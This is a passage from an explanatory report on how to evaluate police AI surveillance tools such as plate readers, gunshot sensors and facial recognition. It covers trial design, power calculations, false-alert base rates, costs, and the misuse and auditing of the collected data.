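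But the city started another crime-reduction programme in the same month as the readers, and the study had no comparison city. Property crime also fell by more than car theft, so the ratio that Mourtgos and Adams used would have risen, whereas they found a fall. National trends explain part of that, since most types of crime were falling across the country and car theft was not. The 20% fall in car theft is the most interesting of the three figures because it ran against the national trend, so either the readers or the other programme may well have helped reduce it.

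A coincidence like the one in Atlantic City would matter much less in a study of 168 agencies, unless agencies usually start a new programme when they install the cameras. West's objection about simultaneous measures is therefore more serious than the complaint that any one city had other things going on.

### When a city switches its system off

A city that ends its contract creates another natural experiment. Chicago stopped using its gunshot sensors in September 2024 after a long political argument. According to Vital City, critics called the cancellation politically motivated. A political motive makes evaluation easier, because the decision is then less likely to coincide with a change in shootings than one made in response to crime figures.

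The UChicago Justice Project compared the first nine months of 2025 with the same months of 2024. In police beats that had lost their sensors, violent crime fell by 11.3% and homicide by 32.1%. The sensors are therefore unlikely to have been preventing a very large share of violence, but the comparison is weak evidence for or against a modest effect. City Journal points out that murders fell by nearly half over four years both in Chicago and in the United States. Chicago was also expanding its violence prevention work. If homicide in the sensor beats would have fallen by 36% without the shutdown, a drop of 32.1% would mean that the shutdown raised it by about 6%.

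The Justice Project's analysis of response times allows a small event study, because SoundThinking has published the monthly gap. A positive number means that officers took longer to reach urgent calls in beats with sensors than in the others:

| | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec | Jan | Feb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in minutes | −0.6 | +1.3 | +1.8 | +1.8 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.5 | −2.5 | −2.4 | −2.2 |

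The average gap was +0.7 minutes from March to August and −1.7 minutes from October to February, so by a simple difference-in-differences estimate, the shutdown saved 2.4 minutes. The monthly figures do not fit that explanation well. The gap had already disappeared in July, barely changed when the sensors were switched off, and dropped sharply only in December. Alerts stopped immediately, so any time officers gained should have shown up by October.

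SoundThinking attributes the pattern to the seasons. One year of data can't prove that either, but comparing the same months in both years partly supports it. By that comparison, response times in the sensor beats improved by about 1.3 minutes more than in the others, roughly half as much. Topper and Ferrazares found a 13% delay when the sensors arrived, and undoing it would save a little over a minute on a ten-minute response, which is close to this result. City Journal doubts that the sensors had a large influence, because Chicago police received only 2,000 to 3,000 alerts a month that had no matching 911 call, against 30,000 to 50,000 urgent calls.

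Researchers could also use the shutdown to test the claim that the sensors saved lives. The University of Chicago Crime Lab published the code for its estimate, so they could rerun it with later data. If the sensors had lowered the fatality rate by four percentage points, the rate should have risen by about that much in the districts that lost them, relative to the rest of the city.

Even if measured well, the rise in thefts after a town switches off its plate readers may not match the fall after it adopted them. Suppose readers cut a town's car thefts from 100 a month to 90, entirely because the people who would have committed the other ten were in jail. If those people are released evenly over the year after the readers are switched off, thefts will have risen only to about 91 after one month. An evaluator who stopped measuring then would conclude that the readers had made almost no difference.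 Thieves can also remain deterred if they don't know the readers are off.

Residents who stopped reporting gunfire because they expected the sensors to do it may also be slow to start calling again once the sensors are removed. Recorded gunfire would then fall for reasons unrelated to safety. Cities also tend to replace what they remove, or keep the crime centre and trained staff that came with it. Comparing outcomes before and after the removal then measures only what the sensors added to everything else the city had acquired by that point.

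Results from single cities conflict. In Denver, car theft kept falling after the plate readers were turned off, but the 28% drop for the year to late June was smaller than the roughly 40% drop that Auto Buzz Today reports for the whole metropolitan area up to early June. Garry's List's *Richmond cut its crime cameras*, an advocacy article, reports a 33% increase in car theft after cameras were withdrawn in Richmond, California. Neither result separates the effect of the cameras from the effects of whatever else was happening in that city.

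Researchers could do a much better study using the hundred or more American cities that have switched off plate readers or cancelled contracts. They could line these cities up by months since the switch-off, compare them with cities that kept their readers, and follow both groups for at least a year. Cancellations prompted by objections to sharing data with immigration agencies would provide better evidence than those made because car theft had already fallen.

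## Designing a trial before deployment

A police force that has not yet installed its system can randomly choose which places get it, so that any other differences between places with and without it are due to chance. In studies of past adoptions, the towns had already decided whether and when to adopt, and some bought plate readers at the peak of a theft wave.

British official guidance favours experiments. HM Treasury's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) tells evaluators to look for a workable experiment first, and notes that digital systems make this easier because somebody controls who can use them and when. The College of Policing's *Impact evaluation* (2025), written for police forces, calls a randomised trial the most robust method. The Treasury revised the Magenta Book, its general evaluation manual, in May 2026, and the Civil Service's *Major shift in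 government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026) mentions a new section on measures aimed at particular places, which include most monitoring systems.

### A trial of car park cameras

Suppose several neighbouring police forces want AI cameras in public car parks. The software looks for people trying door handles or breaking windows and alerts an operator, who can radio a two-person response team that takes no other calls. The earlier trial in Washington's commuter car parks found no significant change in crime, but nobody watched those cameras live, so it remains unclear whether cameras with a fast response would do better.

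The forces start by writing down that they expect vehicle crime to be 13% lower with the cameras in the first year, because the team will catch some thieves in the act and deter others who hear about it. HM Treasury suggests a "pre-mortem", a meeting where everyone assumes the project has failed and proposes reasons. For example, the software might mistake drivers who have lost their keys for thieves, or the team might usually be at the far end of town. The researchers use each reason to decide what to record.

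The trial needs one primary outcome for judging whether the claim has passed. The researchers choose recorded thefts of and from vehicles. Thefts of vehicles alone would be more reliably reported, but there would be too few of them. Because cameras might encourage drivers to report a smashed window, someone also walks round every car park once a week and counts fresh piles of broken glass.

The researchers then list the eligible car parks. Each must have enough vehicle crime to reduce, a power supply for the cameras and an owner who will accept either result of the random draw. If the police insist on covering a particular car park, it gets cameras but stays out of the trial, because including it would make the chances in the draw unequal. The chances were unequal in a trial of extra patrols in Medellín, Colombia. *Outcome Modeling in Design-Based Inference for Spatial Settings* (2026) explains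 that researchers there picked 967 hot spots from 37,055 street segments and randomly assigned 384 of them to six months of extra patrols. Police restrictions on the draw gave some streets a better chance of selection than others. Researchers can correct for this if they know each street's chance, but it complicates the analysis.

The researchers randomise whole car parks. Switching on half the cameras in each one would not work, because a thief who notices a camera may avoid the entire car park. Randomly ignoring half the alerts would measure the added effect of responding to them but not the cameras' deterrent effect, and operators would have to watch thefts and do nothing. The researchers pair car parks with similar crime counts, and a computer randomly picks one from each pair to get the system.

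The other car parks get the same hours of patrol but no cameras, so the comparison isolates the effect of the cameras and their alerts. Sites are at least a kilometre apart, with a buffer area around each, to reduce the chance that thieves who leave one site move to another.

The baseline is three years of monthly crime counts. Follow-up lasts at least one full year to cover every season, and preferably two, in case any deterrent effect fades as thieves learn that the risk of being caught is lower than it seemed.

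During the trial, the researchers log when each camera was working, what it flagged, what the operator decided and when the team arrived. If crime does not fall, the log will show whether the cameras were working but did not prevent crime, or were out of order. The College of Policing recommends this kind of process evaluation, particularly to find out whether the people using an AI tool exercise their own judgement or just accept its output.

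Finally, the researchers pre-register the trial by publishing their plan in a public registry before the first camera goes live. The plan fixes the outcome, the dates, the statistical model and the result that would lead the forces to remove the cameras. It also commits the researchers to comparing car parks by the group each was randomly assigned to, even if some never get working cameras. Suppose installation fails at ten sites, mostly old multi-storey car parks with bad wiring and a lot of theft. Leaving those ten out would make the remaining camera sites look safer than the comparison sites, even if the cameras did nothing.

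The College of Policing advises police forces to tell suppliers that they would benefit from funding an independent evaluation. This advice is reasonable if the contract gives the researchers the data and lets them publish without the supplier's approval. Without those terms, the force could end up with a short, favourable report while a longer one goes unpublished, as happened with Evolv's weapon scanners.

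### How many sites the trial needs

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. The number of sites this takes in each group is approximately

sites per group ≈ 2 × (1/λ + c²) × (2.8 / ln RR)²

Here λ is the number of crimes expected at each site during follow-up. RR is the rate ratio, the crime rate with the system divided by the rate without it, so a 13% fall is an RR of 0.87. The letter c stands for the variation between sites that remains after adjusting for earlier crime counts, as a proportion of the average. *Universal Testing and Treatment as an HIV Prevention Strategy*, which covers planning medical trials, explains that a c of 0.25 means that rates range from roughly 0.5 to 1.5 times the average.

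The formula combines two sources of noise in a site's count. Chance contributes 1/λ and lasting differences between sites contribute c², both expressed as variance divided by the squared mean. The factor of 2 accounts for noise in both groups. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for significance at the 5% level, and 0.84, for 80% power.

For the car parks, with 50 vehicle crimes expected at each and a c of 0.25:

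2 × (0.02 + 0.0625) × (2.8 / 0.139)² ≈ 67 sites per group

A fuller version in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives 70, so the shortcut is good enough for planning.

| Crimes expected per site | Sites per group to detect a 13% fall | 25% fall | 50% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 455 | 107 | 19 |
| 14 | 109 | 26 | 5 |
| 50 | 67 | 16 | 3 |
| 200 | 55 | 13 | 3 |

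The smallest numbers are too low, because the formula works badly with only a handful of sites. The second row is realistic for car parks, since those in Britain's Hawkeye scheme averaged about 14 vehicle crimes each in the year before they got cameras. A trial in similar places would need 109 car parks per group with one year of follow-up, or 80 with two. Longer follow-up cannot bring the number below 51, because it reduces chance variation but not the differences between sites.

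The three years of baseline data allow a much smaller trial. If the researchers ignored them and c were 0.6 instead of 0.25, they would need 307 car parks per group instead of 67. The demanding comparator, on the other hand, requires a larger trial. If the patrols account for much of the reduction in crime and the cameras reduce it by only a further 7%, the trial would need about 246 car parks per group to detect the cameras' effect.

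### Why one city can rarely test an effect on shootings

Shootings are so rare that most sites would probably have very few during a trial. If each site had two, detecting a 13% fall would take 910 sites and about 1,820 shootings. Larger sites do not solve the problem, because with 50 shootings each, the trial would need only 134 sites but 6,700 shootings in total. By comparison, Kansas City's sensor area, which the police chose for its gun violence, had 496 fatal and non-fatal shootings in just over seven years.

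A city could detect a halving of shootings with about 40 sites, but no evidence on cameras or sensors suggests an effect that large. To detect a smaller effect, it could run the trial jointly with other cities. Or it could test an earlier step, such as how soon help reaches a victim, and limit its claims to that step.

A trial that is too small can miss a real effect or exaggerate it. Suppose the forces could afford only 20 car parks per group, with 50 crimes expected at each, and the cameras really do reduce crime by 13%. The trial would have about a one in three chance of finding a significant effect. Even if it found no difference between the groups, the 95% interval would run from a 16% fall to a 19% rise, which includes the true effect. A non-significant result would therefore be little reason to reject the cameras. Only a fall of more than 16% would be significant, so any significant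 benefit the trial found would overstate how much crime the cameras prevent.

Philadelphia's trial of patrol-planning software recorded so few crimes that even a large effect was hard to detect. Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020) report in *Was the pope to blame?* that property crime in the predicted areas was 60% less frequent with marked cars than in the control districts, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each district had three predicted areas per shift, each about 150 metres square. In the control districts, a property crime occurred in at least one of these areas on only 3.3% of days. Across five districts and 90 days, that is about 15 days with a crime, compared with six in the marked-car districts.

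The title refers to a papal visit that cut into the time available for the trial. Taylor and Ratcliffe calculated how much power other versions of the trial would have had to detect the same 60% fall:

| Version of the Philadelphia trial | Statistical power |
|---|---|
| As it happened | 14% |
| Twice as long | 14% |
| Marked cars in 15 districts, none in 5 | 24% |
| 23 districts in each group | 32% |
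| Predicted areas 5 times as large | 36% |
| Predicted areas 10 times as large | 63% |
| Predicted areas 15 times as large | 85% |

The pope's visit was therefore not the cause of the trial's low statistical power. More days would have helped little, probably because differences between the districts were the main source of uncertainty. Only much larger areas brought the power above 80%, and that calculation assumes that a patrol would still prevent 60% of crime in an area 15 times as big. One car could hardly do that, so the larger areas would also need more cars.

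### Random order of roll-out

If every site will get the system but installers can only equip a few at a time, the forces can draw lots for the order. This design, called a stepped wedge, randomises the staggered adoption that researchers studied with plate readers. It suits equipment that will stay in place once installed. *The batched stepped wedge design* notes that a stepped wedge may also need fewer sites than an ordinary trial, because each site is compared with itself. The paper also proposes dividing the sites into batches with separate schedules, which is useful if permits for some of the cameras arrive late.

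The danger is that time passes. Suppose four equal groups of car parks get cameras one quarter apart, the cameras have no effect, and vehicle crime is falling everywhere:

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with cameras | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Groups without cameras | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Crimes in each group | 100 | 96 | 92 | 88 | 84 |

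Quarters with cameras average 88 crimes and quarters without them average 96, so cameras that had no effect appear to have reduced crime by 8%. *Introducing the new CONSORT extension for stepped-wedge cluster randomised trials*, a reporting standard from medicine, warns that this design inherently creates such confounding, and requires researchers to report how they adjusted for time. The simplest protection is to compare groups only within the same quarter, where they differ systematically only in the order they were drawn.

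The design also leaves no car parks without cameras to compare against by quarter 5, so the trial cannot show whether the effect lasts. If the forces can accept the delay, they should make the last group wait a full year for cameras.

*Police Reform in Public Housing Contexts* describes a quasi-experiment that used a similar schedule for police body cameras in New York's public housing, with clusters of police service areas starting to use the cameras one after another.

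### Random days on and off

Facial recognition vans and patrol robots can be moved, and some fixed systems are easy to switch off. A police force can therefore randomise which days a system operates at each place, instead of which places get one. Each place then serves as its own comparison, so lasting differences between places don't bias the result.

Croydon's facial recognition pilot could have been randomised, because its cameras ran only during operations. For each of the 24 operations, the Metropolitan Police could have named two suitable days and tossed a coin to choose one. This would have cost almost nothing, but the estimate would have been imprecise. If the area has about 22 recorded crimes a day, comparing 24 days with the cameras and 24 without could reliably detect only a fall of 16% or more.

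Effects that last into the next day are harder to handle. Suppose a town centre normally has 20 crimes a day, but 16 when the cameras are on and 18 the day after, because some thieves are still wary. If the police switch the cameras on every other day, they compare 16 with 18 and find a fall of 11%. The true fall is 20% on the day the cameras are on and 10% the day after.

*Sweet Spots of Residual Deterrence* describes an Australian experiment that randomly assigned 15 hot spots to targeted patrol or no targeted patrol each day for 248 days. The gaps between patrols varied in length, and Barnes, Williams and colleagues concluded that deterrence lasted four days after the last patrol. If cameras work similarly, a force should randomise in blocks of about two weeks and exclude the first four days of each block from the comparison. This discards 29% of the data, but each remaining day then shows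 the effect of its own condition rather than the previous block's. Four days is only a starting point because the figure comes from police patrols, and deterrence from cameras may fade faster or more slowly.

Leaving a few days between periods with and without cameras does not remove the effect of arrests. If police use facial recognition to catch a burglar who then spends six months in prison, burglaries fall on days with and without cameras, and the comparison shows no benefit. On-off designs can measure short-term deterrence and faster responses, but they miss most of what the Home Office says facial recognition is for. To test that, a force has to randomise whole towns or districts over a year or more.

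### One city with one start date

A city that switches on its entire system on one day has nothing left to randomise. The synthetic control method builds a comparison from a weighted mixture of other cities. Suppose a city had 990, 970 and 950 robberies in the three years before its cameras, and no other city has a similar record. But a mixture of 70% of city X and 30% of city Y matches it exactly:

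| Robberies | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 (with cameras) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City X | 900 | 850 | 800 | 780 |
| City Y | 1,200 | 1,250 | 1,300 | 1,280 |
| 70% X + 30% Y | 990 | 970 | 950 | 930 |
| City with cameras | 990 | 970 | 950 | 850 |

The estimated effect is 80 fewer robberies, or about 9%. To see whether chance could explain it, researchers repeat the calculation for every other city, as if each had installed cameras in year 4. If there are 30 other cities and none has as large a gap, a gap that large would occur by chance about once in 31 times. With only eight other cities, the lowest possible probability is one in nine, so the study could not reach the usual 5% significance level.

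A good match in the past does not guarantee a good forecast. Piza and colleagues used a version of this method, with street segments instead of cities, for the Chicago comparison in which gunshot sensors implausibly appeared to increase shootings. Three years of data are also too few for a convincing match, since many weighted combinations of cities will fit three annual figures. A city should use monthly data over a longer period and publish the list of comparison cities and their weights before it switches anything on. Even then, the method cannot separate the effect of the cameras from the effect of a new police chief who started in the same month.

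HM Treasury also mentions randomising encouragement, an option for software that everybody already has. If every control room can use the video search tool but few do, a force can choose at random which rooms get training first and compare their results with the rest.

### Trials of police AI in 2025 and 2026

Police departments have begun to run randomised trials of AI tools and related technology, though mostly on outcomes other than crime. Professor Scott Mourtgos ran one with drones in Montgomery County, Maryland, from December 2025 to April 2026. The University of South Carolina's *Early research on drones used as first responders reveals potential* calls it the first randomised trial of drones as first responders. In 652 deployments, the median drone arrived 4.6 minutes after the call, compared with 12.3 minutes for patrol officers, and in 19.5% of deployments the pilot decided that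 nobody needed to come in person. These results cover speed and workload, so they don't show whether fewer people got hurt.

San Francisco's police registered a similar trial in March 2026. In *Trial Phoenix* (Coles, 2026), pilots in one district toss a coin for each eligible lower-priority call to decide whether to send a drone. The main outcomes are how long calls wait, how long they take to clear and how they end. Registering these in advance is good practice, but the entry's field for the smallest detectable effect is blank. Having a computer randomize the calls would also be better, because a pilot who is keen to fly, or tired, may be tempted to toss the coin again.

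In Montgomery County, response times improved even for calls that got no drone, apparently because drones had freed officers to answer them. If that happens in San Francisco, randomising calls will understate the drones' effect, because the calls without drones will benefit too. The San Francisco plan includes a second district without drones, which should help, but with only two districts, anything else that changes in either could distort the comparison.

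*Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026) reports mixed but positive results from two pre-registered trials in which software reviewed officers' body-camera footage. The College of Policing's *Evaluation of object recognition software in policing* describes a West Midlands study that focuses on productivity. These projects show that police can work with random assignment and published plans. A trial like the one in the car parks would apply the same methods to crime, which requires more sites and more time.

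### Objections to randomising

*Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* argues that when measurement is the main purpose, delaying a measure in some places is justified only if there is real doubt about whether it helps. The mixed results of earlier camera trials leave plenty of doubt here. Some police officers and residents will object to withholding cameras from half the car parks for a study, and they would be right if the forces already knew that the cameras worked. But limited budgets mean that most places will go without at first anyway, and a lottery is at least as fair a way to choose as lobbying. Where roll-out has to be gradual, the same paper accepts a stepped wedge even without doubt about whether the measure helps.

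A trial's design should also protect the people in the monitored places. *From 'wild west' to 'responsible' AI testing 'in-the-wild'* (Yeung and Li, 2025) examines facial recognition tests by European police, which can harm people who never agreed to take part. Being stopped because of a false match harms a shopper as much during a trial as after deployment. An ethics committee should therefore review the plan, as HM Treasury advises, and the plan should state how many wrongful stops would end the trial. Random assignment cannot justify a deployment that would otherwise be unlawful.

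Randomising an evaluation adds little time. Drawing lots takes an afternoon, and the longer wait is for enough crimes to happen, which a non-randomised study also requires. In 2022, 93 American police agencies committed to an evaluation of fixed plate readers that would at minimum compare results before and after installation. National Policing Institute's *A Multi-Site Evaluation of Automated License Plate Readers* lists the project as completed in June 2024 but lists no publications from it. If 90 agencies without readers had instead drawn lots to decide which would start a year earlier, they could have detected a fall in car theft of about 14%, assuming many thefts per agency and a c of 0.25. A city that cannot wait a year for an answer can sign a one-year contract instead of a five-year one.

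One objection to a trial is that a supplier may update its detection model several times a year, so the version tested may no longer exist by the time the results arrive. HM Treasury treats this as a central difficulty with AI, and recommends repeating evaluations and recording which model was in use.

The comparison stays fair when the supplier updates the system during the trial, because the car parks without cameras go through the same months. Suppose the car parks without cameras average 25 thefts in each half of the year, while those with cameras average 24 in the first half and, after an update, 20 in the second. Over the whole year, the cameras reduced theft by 12%, which is the effect of buying a service that improves along the way. Each half is also a fair comparison on its own, though less precise. The update may not have caused the improvement, since thieves may have learned about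 the response team by then. The supplier could test this by sending the update to a random half of the camera sites first.

Before the trial begins, the forces can fix the system's obvious faults in a few car parks outside the trial. This fits a new "test and learn" annex to the Treasury's manual, which Civil Service World's *Treasury publishes 'significantly revised' Magenta Book* describes as adapting a measure before the full assessment of its impact. After that, the contract should require the trial sites to run the same version that other customers get, so that engineers cannot tune the software for the test.

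A trial's result can also remain useful after the software is updated. If the log shows that the team usually arrived too late, a better detection model will not change much. The forces would have good reason to repeat the trial with a better model if the team was quick but the software missed most thefts.

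## Weighing a measured benefit against costs and errors

A trial can show that a system reduces crime without showing that it is worth having. The system may cost more than the crimes it prevents, lead police to stop innocent people at gunpoint, or use up money that would have prevented more crime elsewhere. Mourtgos and Adams, whose study associated plate readers with an 11% fall in car theft, write in City Journal that their research did not address the costs.

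### A net-benefit calculation

A city can set the two sides against each other:

net benefit = (crimes prevented × harm per crime) − money cost − (errors × harm per error) − (misuses × harm per misuse)

Suppose a city would have 1,000 car thefts a year without plate readers, and a trial finds that the readers prevent 8% of them, with a 95% interval from 2% to 14%. The city values the harm from each theft at $8,000. It rents 100 cameras for $3,000 each per year, spends $50,000 on staff time, and values the harm from wrongful stops and misuse at another $50,000. *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), a reprint of a Washington Post investigation, reports that Flock has offered cities roughly that price per camera.

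| | Low end of interval | Best estimate | High end of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts prevented | 20 | 80 | 140 |
| Value of thefts prevented | $160,000 | $640,000 | $1,120,000 |
| Cameras and staff | −$350,000 | −$350,000 | −$350,000 |
| Wrongful stops and misuse | −$50,000 | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Net benefit | −$240,000 | +$240,000 | +$720,000 |

The fall in theft is statistically significant, but the net benefit could be negative. The readers break even if they prevent 50 thefts, a 5% fall. If the city treats the interval as a probability distribution centred on 8%, there is about a one in six chance that the readers cost more than they are worth. A city that relies on a trial from somewhere else faces a wider range of possible results, because effects vary between places.

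The answer also depends on the value of a theft. At $4,000 instead of $8,000, the best estimate becomes a loss of $80,000.

A positive net benefit is not enough if the same money could do more elsewhere. Suppose $350,000 spent on detectives would prevent 60 thefts a year, with no wrongful stops. The net benefit would be $480,000 − $350,000 = $130,000. To beat that, the readers would have to prevent at least 67 thefts a year instead of 50.

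Some costs are rare but very large. City Journal mentions a former Minnesota officer who collected over $1 million in settlements after about 100 colleagues looked up the officer's driving licence record. If plate readers gave a city a 2% chance each year of having to pay $1 million, the city should add $20,000 to its estimate of their yearly cost, even though it would pay no settlement in most years.

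### Base rates and false alerts

Suppose 1 person in 10,000 carries a weapon, and a scanner catches 99% of weapons but raises a false alarm for 1% of people without one. In a million scans, it catches 99 of the 100 people carrying weapons. It also raises 9,999 false alarms among the other 999,900 people, so only about one alarm in 100 is correct.

The general formula is

share of alerts that are correct = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

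Here p is the share of people who carry a weapon (the base rate), d is the share of weapons the scanner detects, and f is the share of unarmed people who set it off. At a door where 1 person in 100 was armed, half of the same scanner's alerts would be correct.

New York's police tested Evolv's scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days. The 2,749 scans produced 118 false positives, a rate of 4.29%, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. An opinion article from Roosevelt House, a policy institute at Hunter College, puts total alerts at 130, so 91% of them were false.

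Finding no guns does not show that the scanners would miss one. If 1 rider in 10,000 had a gun, a test of this size would have about a three in four chance of encountering none. The opinion article also estimates that two scanners at each of the 472 stations would cost $22.6 million a year, not counting pay for the officers who run them.

Sellers and police forces often quote false alerts as a share of everyone scanned, while critics quote them as a share of all alerts. The first figure can be tiny while the second is large, because very few of the people who pass the camera are wanted.

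Two police forces using facial recognition in London have had very different results. POST reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct, and BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* puts the number of faces scanned at more than three million. The British Transport Police, which patrols the railways, had scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations by June 2026. The system's only alert was wrong, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, a group that campaigns against the technology.

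Plate readers can have the same problem. In Oak Park, a village next to Chicago, eight Flock cameras scanned more than five million plates in 21 months. In a memo titled *May 2024 Flock Analysis*, the chair of the village's police oversight committee counted 32 stops for stolen cars, 15 of them mistaken (Barnhart, 2024).

| System | Scans | False | Correct | False per scan | Share of alerts that were false | Source |
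|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police facial recognition | Over 3 million | 10 | 2,067 | 0.0003% | 0.5% | POST, BBC |
| Oak Park plate readers (stops for stolen cars) | Over 5 million | 15 | 17 | 0.0003% | 47% | Barnhart |
| New York subway scanners | 2,749 | 118 | 12 | 4.3% | 91% | ABC News, Roosevelt House |
| Railway facial recognition, to June 2026 | Over 330,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.0003% | 100% | Big Brother Watch |

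Three of these systems had the same false-alert rate per scan, about three in a million, but the share of their alerts that were false ranged from 0.5% to 100%, mainly because they produced different numbers of correct alerts. The railway figures come from a single alert, so they are a poor guide to the system's long-run accuracy. Croydon's pilot, with one false alert and 173 arrests, looks good on both measures.

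Errors can also affect some groups more than others. Eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts involved people from Black ethnic backgrounds. According to the BBC, the force said in its report that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. But if a fifth of the people who passed the cameras were Black, eight or more out of ten would occur by chance only about once in 13,000. The force's conclusion would hold only if nearly half of the passers-by were Black, or if it used another comparison, such as with the make-up of the watchlist.

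Counting only wrongful arrests would miss many people affected by errors. In February 2024, the software matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a picture of his brother, and officers stopped him near London Bridge. They threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints, according to the High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026).

### Wrongful stops from plate readers

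The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026) examined 27 cases since 2018 in which fixed license plate readers led police to innocent people. Officers pointed guns in nearly two-thirds of the cases. Cameras misread the plate in about a third, and the rest involved human error. In San Diego, police looking for a red Alfa Romeo arrested three people in a different red Alfa Romeo, which had been five miles from the crime. One of them spent nearly a month in jail.

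The institute is suing two cities over license plate readers, and it collected its cases of error from media reports and court records. These cases show how serious an error can be but not how often errors happen.

Los Angeles has better figures, though they are incomplete. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) examined alerts from cameras inside police cars in August and September 2025. It reports that these alerts led to the recovery of 337 stolen cars and to 74 arrests. In another 161 cases, the car turned out not to be stolen, but a more accurate camera would not have prevented the error because the camera had read the plate correctly. Some of these cars had been stolen and recovered, but nobody had taken them off the list.

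404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* describes the 161 cases as police stops. The inspector general's report does not show that all of them were, since officers may have discovered some of the mistakes before stopping anyone.

The alerts led to one error for every 2.1 recoveries. Ignoring other effects, they would do more good than harm as long as the average error did less than 2.1 times as much harm as the average recovery did good. The threshold would be lower if owners or patrols would have found some of the 337 cars without the alerts.

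### Misuse and the limits of self-audit

Plate readers store the movements of people who aren't suspected of a crime, and officers can search those records without a warrant. The Washington Post found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of misusing the readers. In 26 of these cases, the targets were wives, girlfriends, former partners, those partners' new partners or women the officers wanted to meet. One police chief in Georgia looked up his former girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times.

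Flock told the newspaper that officers who misuse its technology are a small share of its 140,000 active users. Fifty officers would be about one in 2,800 users, but the amount of known misuse, like the amount of recorded crime, depends partly on how much is discovered.

Some of the recent rise in reported cases of misuse may come from better auditing. Suppose 500 officers misuse the readers in one year, and audits and complaints uncover 50 of these cases, or 10%. The next year only 300 officers do so, but better audits uncover 120 cases, or 40%. Known cases have more than doubled, although misuse has fallen by 40%.

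Police departments mostly audit their own license plate searches, using logs in which officers give a reason for each search. The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) reports that in Norfolk, Virginia, the reason given for nearly a third of 230,000 searches was "cj", "stolen" or "inv". One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" and nobody noticed. A supervisor can't tell from such entries whether a search was legitimate.

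The people who audit the use of a monitoring system may also misuse it. In Milwaukee, one officer's searches were discovered only because a victim checked her license plate on a public website, according to IBTimes UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed as Officers Face Allegations* (2026). City Journal reports that prosecutors later charged an internal affairs detective who had worked on such a case with misusing the system himself. In Los Angeles, department policy requires periodic audits of access to license plate data, but the inspector general found only one audit report, from 2022.

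Self-audits sometimes work. In June, police in Gwinnett County, Georgia, gained access to a new auditing system that let administrators review officers' searches. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Inside the Gwinnett County police audit that exposed license plate data abuse* reports that two officers face charges of misusing plate data. Flock sells a tool that flags suspicious patterns, such as repeated searches for one car, but departments decide whether to switch it on.

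Outside auditors have less reason than the agencies themselves to overlook misuse. California State Auditor (2020) reviewed four agencies and concluded that they must better protect people's privacy. Mourtgos and Adams, writing in City Journal, report that none of the four had audited any user's searches, and they propose mandatory outside audits. They point to the FBI, which audits the agencies that use its databases and can revoke their access.

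Some misuse would happen without plate readers. In 2016, the Associated Press counted more than 325 cases over three years in which police staff lost their jobs or faced suspension for misusing confidential databases. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, made a similar argument about a Georgia police chief, saying he "was going to do this, one way or another". But plate readers do add some harm, because a network of them can show where someone went this morning, whereas a driving licence record gives a home address.

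### Whether privacy can be traded for safety

Langley told an audience that misuse was "a trade-off that I can make", given the more than one million criminal investigations that Flock says it supported in a year. Mourtgos and Adams also think communities should weigh privacy against the reduction in crime, although they want tighter rules on who can search the data and how long police keep it. On this view, loss of privacy is a harm like any other. A city can reduce it, for example by deleting records sooner, and accept what remains if the benefit is large enough.

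The people harmed by a monitoring system may not be the people who benefit from it, and the company that decides the benefit justifies the harm is in neither group. Langley's figure of a million investigations counts cases Flock says it supported, not additional cases solved.

Others argue that rights limit what police may do, whatever the benefit. For example, police may not search every house in a street, even if doing so would reliably turn up stolen goods. The Institute for Justice says that tracking people's everyday movements without a warrant violates the US Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. Statewatch wants the law to prohibit facial recognition in most cases. It accepts that objections based on inaccuracy will become less convincing as the software improves, but says better software would not remove its concerns about autonomy and democratic life.

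The two sides disagree mainly about whether recording an innocent person's movements is wrong in itself. Good audits can make the trade worthwhile if the harm comes only from errors and misuse, but neither audits nor a fall in crime can make up for recording that is itself wrong. Critics of a strict limit argue that few legal rights are absolute. European human rights law, for instance, lets the state interfere with private life if the interference is lawful and proportionate. Evidence of benefit matters under that test, because it is hard to justify scanning thousands of people for little benefit. Essex police made one arrest for about every 19,000 faces they scanned in 2024 and 2025, according to figures Statewatch quotes, compared with one for every 2,700 in Croydon.

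Courts do not always examine that evidence. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition policy, arguing that it gave officers too much discretion. The High Court ruled in April 2026 that the policy was clear enough to be lawful. The claimants had not argued that the policy was disproportionate, and the judges refused to consider expert reports on the technology's reach and effectiveness because these were not relevant to the legal question. Page (2026) writes in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered.

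After the Metropolitan Police won a judicial review over its use of live facial recognition, its commissioner, Mark Rowley, said the technology "works" and cited more than 2,100 arrests (Metropolitan Police, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*). The ruling is not evidence that the technology works, because the court said it was not concerned with the technology's merits as a policing tool.

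### How public bodies decide

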